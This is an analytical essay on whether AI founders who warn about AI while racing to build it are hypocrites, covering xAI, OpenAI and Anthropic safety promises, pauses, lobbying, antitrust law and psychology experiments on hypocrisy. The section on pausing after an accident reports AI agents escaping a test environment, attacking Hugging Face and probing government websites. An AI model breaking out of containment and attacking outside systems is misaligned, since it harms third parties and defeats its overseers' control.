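In May 2024 xAI joined other AI companies in promising to publish a plan for handling severe risks, and it kept that promise late. It produced a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months, but the revision took six. The revised version sets limits that a model must meet before release. For example, the model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions that xAI puts to it on subjects such as biological weapons.

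Former employees give a much worse picture of how the company works. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays their accounts from The Verge. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and that Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Another said many people had grown disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. By then half of xAI's founders had left. Musk said some of them left in a reorganisation to make the company faster. The two former employees' accounts agree, and Grok's behaviour makes them easier to believe, though anonymous former employees may have grudges.

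In January 2026 Grok let users digitally undress people in photographs. Axios describes it as prone to making sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children. This is more damaging to Musk's defence that the race is safer with him in it than to the defence that he is pursuing reform. The safety defence requires xAI to be more careful than its rivals, and preventing a chatbot from undressing children is a fairly easy test of care. But the pause letter was mainly about other dangers, and a founder could be careless about images and still want a treaty on superintelligence.

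Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Lopatto and Robertson, who reported from the courtroom, noted that his own testimony may have allowed it in. He didn't help his case when Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Musk asked, "Why would it be a card?", although xAI publishes such documents too and calls them model cards.

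In September 2026 Musk had a chance to make a larger promise. Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that laboratories should slow down, and he called on every company to join Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would do so. Musk wrote, "Dario is right", as NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports, but he made no promise in his post. Two days later Trump attacked the idea. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, complains that neither Musk nor Altman had defended it since, though Grech was writing only five days after the essay appeared.

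The post is consistent with a strategy for reform, because Musk was publicly agreeing with a competitor about slowing down, less than three weeks after the report that he wanted to build first. But agreeing required no sacrifice from him. The usual excuse for not acting alone was also especially weak, because two of his main rivals had just offered to give the evaluators access.

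## Did other laboratories act on their own calls for restraint?

A founder who competes only because his rivals won't stop should hold back once they offer to. This test is hard to apply to Musk, because he has said little about what his rivals would have to do. OpenAI and Anthropic are better cases, because both made written promises to stop in certain circumstances, and in 2026 the heads of both said publicly that AI development should slow down.

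### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

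OpenAI's offer to stop while a careful rival carried on is more generous than an ordinary conditional commitment. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader of a two-team race could take every precaution if the runner-up stopped. But the clause lets OpenAI decide whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and gives nobody else a way to enforce the offer.

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* sought to reassure people by citing the charter clause about assisting other developers rather than racing them, which it described as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. It also said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. A month later the pause letter quoted that remark and said the time had come, but OpenAI did not pause.

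In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of commitments without mentioning the clause. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) goes a little too far in concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause in it. Altman wrote only that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. He gave no trigger for this that an outsider could check. He also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, so he should have explained what had become of the clause.

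Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help under the clause. Its founders left OpenAI because they wanted to be more careful, and Karpf (2026) judges in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is now winning the race. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic isn't close to AGI or isn't careful enough, and the clause gives outsiders no way to disprove either claim.

OpenAI has not behaved as if it might soon step aside for Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, and the Trump administration declared the company a supply chain risk. Desmarais reports that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. The dispute was about how customers may use a model, not how fast to build one, so it isn't a direct test of the Charter. But it illustrates what laboratories say they fear, that a rival will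 quickly take any business they give up on principle.

### What OpenAI asked governments for

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of ability. The next month *TIME* magazine reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, then a draft. In a paper it sent them in 2022, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system.

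These positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone can want licences for very powerful future systems and still think GPT-3 doesn't need one. But officials in Brussels heard requests for both more and less regulation, while voters heard only the request for more.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, the California bill that Musk endorsed, is harder to defend. The bill required the sort of safety planning and outside checks that Altman had recommended to the Senate. OpenAI argued in August 2024 that such a law would slow innovation and that the federal government should deal with dangers of this kind. Congress was not about to act, which weakened that argument. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, after it had suffered a serious accident of its own.

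### Pausing after an accident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), slowed its other development and paused work on Astra, its next flagship model. By early September it was releasing Astra. Later that month it again paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites.

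Both pauses followed accidents, and neither was part of an agreement with a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the first one. A company that cared only about profit would also stop a system that had broken into someone else's computers, if only to avoid being sued. The pauses are therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI wants a general slowdown, but they show that a leading laboratory can stop some of its most important work for weeks and remain competitive.

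### Anthropic's reason for building

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends heavily on how people build it. Anthropic is supposed to reduce the danger by building carefully, publishing its safety methods and pressing other companies to match it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says that once a few recruits have done this, the companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

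Amodei admits that the strategy involves a trade-off, because a leading laboratory has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a laboratory that isn't in front. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this admission to argue that if Anthropic can raise standards from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward.

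Musk's supporters defend him by saying that he competes because others won't stop, whereas Amodei thinks that a careful laboratory does good by competing. Amodei's argument could justify building even if every rival offered to stop, so it matters what Anthropic has promised about stopping.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. The promise depended mainly on Anthropic's own safeguards, not on what its rivals did. No law required Anthropic to keep the promise, and the company could change the policy at any time.

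Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026. *Semafor* reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a respectable argument for the change, since stopping alone in a prisoner's dilemma may achieve nothing. But Anthropic could have met that concern by promising to stop if named rivals also stopped. The policy it chose would leave it free to continue in a close race, when the danger is greatest.

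Four months later, on 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing AI, as Axios reports. Musk's defenders would recognise this position, because Anthropic wanted a way to pause everyone but declined to pause alone. In November, however, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are compatible, because one can want the ability to pause without wanting to pause now. But if Amodei thinks a pause is undesirable even when everyone takes part, then his rivals' refusal to pause isn't what keeps him building.

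thezvi wants Amodei to answer exactly this question, by saying whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. He suspects that the answer is no. Amodei's stated reasons for rejecting a pause include the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, which a pause that bound everyone would deal with, and the benefits of AI, which it would delay.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. This resembles the 2023 promise, but it is a remark in an essay and includes no test for when to stop, so it depends entirely on Anthropic's willingness to reach an unwelcome conclusion about itself.

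Amodei has at least been fairly consistent about the pause letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. People can disagree with him, but they can't accuse him of asking for a pause in 2023 and then ignoring it.

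### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Employers could easily support the petition because it asked the government, rather than them, to act.

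Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each generation of models safe, but did not want them to stop training. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier laboratory gives outside evaluators the same sort of continuing access as its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
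3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the plan's first step regardless of what its rivals did, but the other two steps depended on other people. Within two days, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had joined Altman and Musk in expressing support. However, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

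Katja Grace had asked whether a pause would really fail if these four men all decided they wanted one. All four had now said that AI should slow down, though not that it should pause. Their agreement wasn't quite enough, because there were other competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, one of the richest of those competitors, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to *ETV Bharat*.

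Meta's delay and OpenAI's pauses give Zuckerberg's argument some weight, because they suggest that companies can sometimes hold back without an agreement. But companies delay models because they have noticed a problem. An agreement would also restrain a laboratory that had overlooked a problem, or one that knew about it and would release the model anyway.

President Trump was a bigger obstacle. He called fear of AI a "hoax", as *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports, and rejected a slowdown. On 29 September he nevertheless signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. It is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

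### Does competition law prevent an agreement?

Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could look like a deal between competitors to limit output or slow innovation. Another law gives some joint research only partial protection, so the firm suggests that companies involve the government and says Congress may need to create an exemption.

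Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 what safety cooperation the law allowed, so the laboratories did not invent this problem in 2026 to excuse themselves. Felstead (2025) quotes the request in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* and considers several kinds of cooperation, including an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of legal action may deter companies from trying them.

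Antitrust law might also interfere with OpenAI's Charter. If the two leading laboratories agreed that one would stop competing with the other, regulators would probably scrutinize the agreement. Even a public offer to stop if rivals stop could worry a company's lawyers, because regulators sometimes treat such offers as invitations to collude. This makes it a little less suspicious that Musk, Altman and Amodei have not made precise offers.

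Competition law doesn't stop a laboratory from slowing down on its own, letting evaluators in or publishing its safety methods, nor does it stop laboratories from campaigning together for a law. Since the 1960s the US Supreme Court has allowed competitors to petition the government jointly, even for rules that would reduce competition. A laboratory can therefore reasonably say that it needs permission to agree with its rivals on a limit on the pace of development, but it can't cite competition law as a reason for failing to support such a limit in Congress.

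### What they had done by December

None of the promises and proposals of that autumn had legal force, and most of the action was by single companies:

| Promise or proposal | What it depended on | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company's own decision | Work had begun, but with less access than promised, according to thezvi |
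| Limits on pace agreed between laboratories | Rivals' consent and the government's help | No agreement had become public |
| International coordination | The American and Chinese governments | The White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| White House accord | Each company's own decision | Six companies had signed |
| A delay to Anthropic's next model | Anthropic's own decision | Anthropic had moved the start of training from November to January |

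OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators the day Amodei made it, which is the best evidence for his Race to the Top. But both companies then seem to have found the promise inconvenient. thezvi credits both for letting evaluators in, but says the evaluators don't have the full access that employees do, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators and is paying it $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to report something embarrassing.

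Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than either of OpenAI's pauses. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens of technical staff had already moved. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead.

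The company has also adopted a weaker version of a rule that it wants for everyone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei has suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. Anthropic's shorter wait is close to the limited restraint that Johnson came to recommend.

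One reason for caution is that only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started training the model. Another is that much of the extra work will make the model harder to steal, which the company would want anyway. Some critics also think the proposed rule is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, says that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically.

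The delay also wasn't a response to an offer from a rival, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to one. It may be a better test of other laboratories. If they use the six weeks to catch up, that will strengthen the argument that restraint by one company is useless. If some adopt similar delays, that will support Hourdequin's view that restraint can persuade others to cooperate.

### The share sale

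Many critics noticed that Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with him that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Amodei's company was ahead in the race. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the harsher reading that the essay was a marketing ploy for the share sale, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word.

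A company that warns its product might get out of control also suggests that the product is powerful. A slowdown could also help a company that is already ahead. The American Conservative argues that a slowdown would create a cartel, because small companies couldn't afford to follow rules that Anthropic and OpenAI could. Like Philip Morris's support for tobacco regulation, a company's support for a rule that protects its own position is poor evidence that it cares about the public. Amodei says that Anthropic has advocated regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

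The share sale on 19 November briefly valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. A wish to impress buyers before the sale might explain the September essay, but it does not explain well why he announced a costly delay afterwards, when the company had new shareholders to satisfy.

### Anthropic's lobbyists

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, makes a more damaging criticism. He agreed with much of Amodei's November essay, in which Amodei asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models. But Bullock says that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, a draft that the industry wrote in October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden certain state laws on AI and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. In November, Amodei wrote that states should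 be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

Anthropic has supported some regulation of AI, so Bullock is too sweeping in concluding that everything about its lobbying fits a company that wants to race with as little democratic oversight as possible. In 2024, after California's legislators amended SB 1047 in response to Anthropic's criticisms, the company told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian law that requires developers to publish their safety plans, and Amodei publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

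Still, Bullock's complaint fits a pattern. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to rely less on penalties for companies that hadn't yet caused harm, and the October draft would have restricted the government in a similar way. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* also criticised Amodei for wanting transparency first and binding rules later, even though he says the danger might be very close. His November proposals would largely meet that criticism if Anthropic campaigns for them.

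Bullock proposes a simple test in which someone writes the strong federal bill Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that the company will oppose it but says he would love to be wrong.

Trump would probably veto such a bill, so Anthropic would risk fairly little by supporting it only in public. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could override a veto only with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, so even if they all voted for the bill, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Sending lobbyists to win over those Republicans would be much better evidence than another essay from Anthropic.

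## Does accusing such founders of hypocrisy do good or harm?

When critics call a founder a hypocrite for building what he warns about, he can resolve the inconsistency by giving up either the building or the warnings. Keeping quiet is far easier, so the accusation may silence founders without slowing them down.

Critch complains that people attack frontier laboratories for admitting that AI could cause human extinction, often without asking what kind of hypocrisy is involved. He thinks attacks on reformative hypocrisy can reduce humanity's chances of survival. He wants critics to reward founders who are honest about their position and act in support of reform, and not to confuse them with founders who don't. This includes laboratories that are late to admit their position, which seems sensible because they would otherwise have little reason to admit it.

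### What different critics encourage

Critch says this selective treatment is needed to "create the right incentives", but he doesn't work them out. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a founder is going to build AGI anyway. Public praise is worth 10 to him and public scorn is worth −10. Backing a strict law is worth −3, and lobbying against it is worth 3.

| How critics behave | He says nothing and lobbies against the law | He calls for the law and backs it | He calls for the law and secretly lobbies against it |
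|---|---|---|---|
| They scorn anyone who builds what he warns about | 3 | −13 | −7 |
| They praise anyone who calls for regulation | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| They praise reformers and scorn pretenders | 3 | 7 | 13, or −7 if they catch him |

The founder does best by saying nothing if critics scorn every mismatch between words and conduct, and by pretending to support regulation if they praise every call for it. Selective critics can make honest reform his best choice, but only if they catch enough pretenders. If they catch a pretender with probability *q*, the average payoff from pretending is 13 − 20*q*, which is below the 7 from honest reform only when *q* is above 30 per cent. If scorn lowered a pretender's payoff by 30 instead of 10, catching 15 per cent would be enough. Secret lobbying is hard to detect, so critics who take Critch's advice should probably scorn the pretenders they catch much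 more strongly than they praise reformers.

The founder who says nothing gets 3 whatever the critics do, because people who attack only hypocrisy have nothing to accuse him of. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who thinks debating extinction is a waste of time, can build whatever he likes without contradicting himself. *Our Hypocrisy Blind Spot*, an excerpt in Behavioral Scientist from Michael Hallsworth's 2025 book, describes a similar problem in politics. If voters hound politicians for the slightest inconsistency, Hallsworth argues, decent people who know their own flaws will stay out, and the people who replace them won't notice their flaws or won't care. But he doesn't want people to excuse all hypocrisy, because malign deception can destroy the systems a society depends on.

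### The case for being harsh

Critics of the AI companies can reply that leniency would let a company gain a good reputation from a few interviews. No court can enforce the White House accord, and Anthropic was free to weaken its own promise to pause. If journalists and campaigners also go easy on founders who sound worried, the companies will face even less restraint.

There is also a more general reason to keep making the accusation. *The function of hypocrisy norms* connects people's objections to hypocrisy with a society's need for reliable moral signals. If nobody objected when a founder's warnings turned out to be empty, listeners would soon ignore such warnings from everyone, including the founders who meant them.

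Criticism may already have had some effect. Transformer complained that Amodei wanted transparency first and binding rules later, and in November he asked for mandatory testing. But his request also followed a summer of serious accidents, which could have changed his mind without the criticism.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Connor Leahy, who signed the pause letter as head of Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe accuse many people who worry about AI safety of lying to gain influence. They say that too many of the people they talked to about a pause thought AGI progress should stop but considered this infeasible, so campaigned for something milder and kept quiet about their real view. Leahy and Gabe argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive.

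Advocates of a halt say that when they call for one, people tell them that most of the AI safety community disagrees, and point to its support for policies like Anthropic's, which allow development to continue. Every insider who keeps quiet therefore makes it harder for others to speak out.

One reader objected that this is misleading at worst, and that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15, as long as he doesn't hide his preference for $20. Another reader asked whether most people at the laboratories believe that AGI progress should stop. If they don't, the accusation treats ordinary disagreement as secret dishonesty. This is a serious problem for Leahy and Gabe, because they rely mostly on private conversations that nobody else can check.

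A third reader offered a public example from the Senate hearing where Altman proposed licences for AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. After the researcher Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". The reader calls this a lie of omission. That seems too strong, since Blumenthal had just quoted the more alarming statement, but Altman did pass up an easy chance to repeat it.

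Much like Critch, Leahy and Gabe want founders to say plainly and publicly what they believe. They try to get this by shaming founders who keep quiet, while Critch would reward those who speak. The table suggests that critics should do both, because otherwise founders can safely stay silent. But critics can check what a founder has said much more easily than what the founder privately believes.

### What experiments have found

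Psychologists have tested whether people dislike hypocrites for being inconsistent or for misleading others. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, propose that someone who condemns a wrong also gives the impression that he doesn't commit it. They ran five studies:

1. People who condemned bad behaviour seemed morally better to the participants.
2. Condemning the behaviour was more convincing than directly claiming to behave well.
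3. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied about their own conduct. For example, they thought less of a character who illegally downloaded music if the character had condemned downloading than if he or she had denied doing it.
4. "Honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it, did not get a negative rating.
5. Hypocrites who admitted only to some unrelated fault got no such forgiveness.

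According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants judged honest hypocrites no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing. If these findings apply to AI founders, Musk's silence about his company when he signed the pause letter should bother people more than his running xAI openly afterwards. The fifth study suggests that to correct a false impression, a founder has to admit that he is building what he says nobody should be allowed to build, not just that his company has made mistakes.

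These results support Critch's distinction between honest and dishonest hypocrisy, but they also make his worry less urgent, because people seem to forgive honest hypocrites without being told to. Less encouragingly, researchers who studied attitudes to dishonesty conclude, in a summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that others penalize people socially even more for admitting to moral nuance than for hypocrisy.

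The findings may be compatible, because an honest hypocrite still upholds the rule he breaks, while someone with a nuanced view relaxes it. If so, people might respond better to "Nobody should build AGI without regulation, and I am building it" than to "AGI is safer if careful people build it". Musk and Amodei have mostly said things closer to the second statement.

A founder also needs people to believe his warnings, and the closest evidence on this comes from climate science. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, recruited 3,646 American adults online. Each read about a talk in which a leading climate researcher advised people to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. An audience member then asked about the researcher's own home. In one version he had a modest house,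 green electricity and efficient appliances, while in the other he had a large house with a high energy bill and neither green electricity nor efficient appliances.

Participants rated the researcher's credibility from −1 to +1. He averaged 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one. This replicated the team's earlier result in *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016), where the averages were 0.55 and 0.00. But support for his policy fell by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, it fell by 0.07 points, which could easily have been chance. So the large house reduced his credibility by 22 per cent of the scale and support for most of the policies by about 5 per cent.

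Attari and colleagues emphasise a much larger difference. Of the 34 participants who found the researcher least credible, 26 opposed the carbon tax, while 69 of the 81 who found him most credible supported it. This is weaker evidence because the experiment varied his house, not his credibility. People who already disliked the tax may have marked him down for recommending it. Participants rated him slightly lower when he recommended nuclear power or a stable population, the two least popular policies, which suggests this sometimes happens.

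In a second study, with 1,772 participants, the researcher had either flown a great deal or wasted energy at home. If he had since cut back, even partly, the participants found him about as credible as someone with a low carbon footprint.

### From a researcher's house to a company

None of these experiments was about companies or AI, and both sets relied on what people said after reading about an imaginary person. Some results probably apply better than others to founders of AGI laboratories.

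A founder may lose more credibility than the climate researcher did, because he can profit from his own warning. The reader who discussed Altman's testimony says that many people see laboratory leaders acting inconsistently with their talk of extinction and conclude that the talk is a marketing strategy. But a founder also knows his product better than most people, and a warning about it could hurt his sales. Smokers would have paid attention if a tobacco executive had told them in 1955 that cigarettes cause cancer, even if he had kept selling them.

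The idea of a false signal applies less well to a famous laboratory. People who hear Altman call for regulation know that OpenAI is still building AI. But he could mislead them about what his lobbyists do or how carefully the company tests its models, because the public can't see those things.

Reforming is also much harder for a founder. The researcher could move to a smaller house and keep his job, while a founder who stopped building AGI might have no company left. But if people reward partial reform, as they did in the second study, a founder could regain some trust by delaying a model or letting in outside evaluators.

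Even a large loss of trust may not affect the law much. Attari and colleagues cite research finding that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. A founder's public reputation may therefore matter less than whether he or his critics can organise support for a bill.

### Can people be held to principles they only profess?

The political theorist Jon Elster thinks that even insincere talk of principle can do good. His *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (Elster, 2005), the French translation of a 1995 essay, discusses the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and Paris from 1789 to 1791. He assumes that the delegates cared only about their own interests and asks why they would still appeal to the common good. One reason is that they needed to persuade delegates who had no stake in the question.

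A selfish speaker can't persuade those people with a principle that suits him perfectly, because that would look suspicious. If the rich say that a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else will benefit everyone, few people will believe them. They do better to propose a cut that includes some poorer people and leaves out some of the rich. The weak therefore get more than they would from open bargaining, which Elster calls the "civilizing force of hypocrisy".

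On this reasoning, Musk's support for SB 1047 is more convincing than his support for the pause letter, because the bill would have restricted his own company, while the letter's ceiling suited xAI. Even a cynic who thinks he supported the bill only to look responsible should be glad that he had to support it to look that way.

The effect isn't always civilizing. Elster describes how Yale in the 1920s wanted to admit fewer Jewish students but didn't want to announce a quota. It instead adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which sounded fair but reduced admissions from New York, where many Jewish applicants lived. A laboratory could likewise use "safety" to justify a rule whose main effect was to keep out competitors.

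Stating a principle in public can also bind the speaker later. Damele, in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, reports Elster's view that a large audience makes it harder for a speaker to back down. This can make agreement harder to reach. When Italy was writing its postwar constitution, Amintore Fanfani partly gave up his position in a closed committee, which led to a compromise, and Damele thinks he could hardly have done so in public. Critics who treat every change of position as hypocrisy may therefore make it harder for founders to move towards stricter rules, as well as away from them.

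Anthropic's promise to pause is a good test of whether public principles bind AI companies. Anthropic made the promise publicly, but weakened it in February 2026. Publicity didn't make the company keep its promise, though it may have encouraged the company to weaken it openly instead of quietly ignoring it.

xAI, by contrast, did publish its promised safety plan, though late. Anyone could see whether the plan had appeared, but publishing a document is also much cheaper than pausing. Two cases can't show whether the low cost or the easy checking mattered more, but they give little reason to expect that embarrassment alone will make a laboratory keep an expensive promise.

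### What a fair critic would say

A founder who calls for a pause while building AGI already knows he is doing both, and he can answer a charge of hypocrisy by dropping the call for a pause. A critic would do better to name something the founder should fix.

If a founder concealed something, the critic should say what it was, such as Musk's silence about X.AI when he signed the pause letter. The experiments suggest that people resent concealment more than an open contradiction. A founder can avoid concealment by stating his interests whenever he asks for a rule.

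If a founder says he is competing only because others won't stop, the critic should ask him to state the condition under which he would stop. Even if competition law discourages him from formally offering to stop if his rivals do, he could still describe the law that would make him stop.

If a founder's laboratory is doing harm, a critic can say so without deciding whether the founder is sincere. Grok altered photographs to undress people without their consent, which would have been just as bad if Musk had never warned about AI. A critic can apply the same standard to Meta or Cohere, so founders who never warned anyone wouldn't escape criticism.
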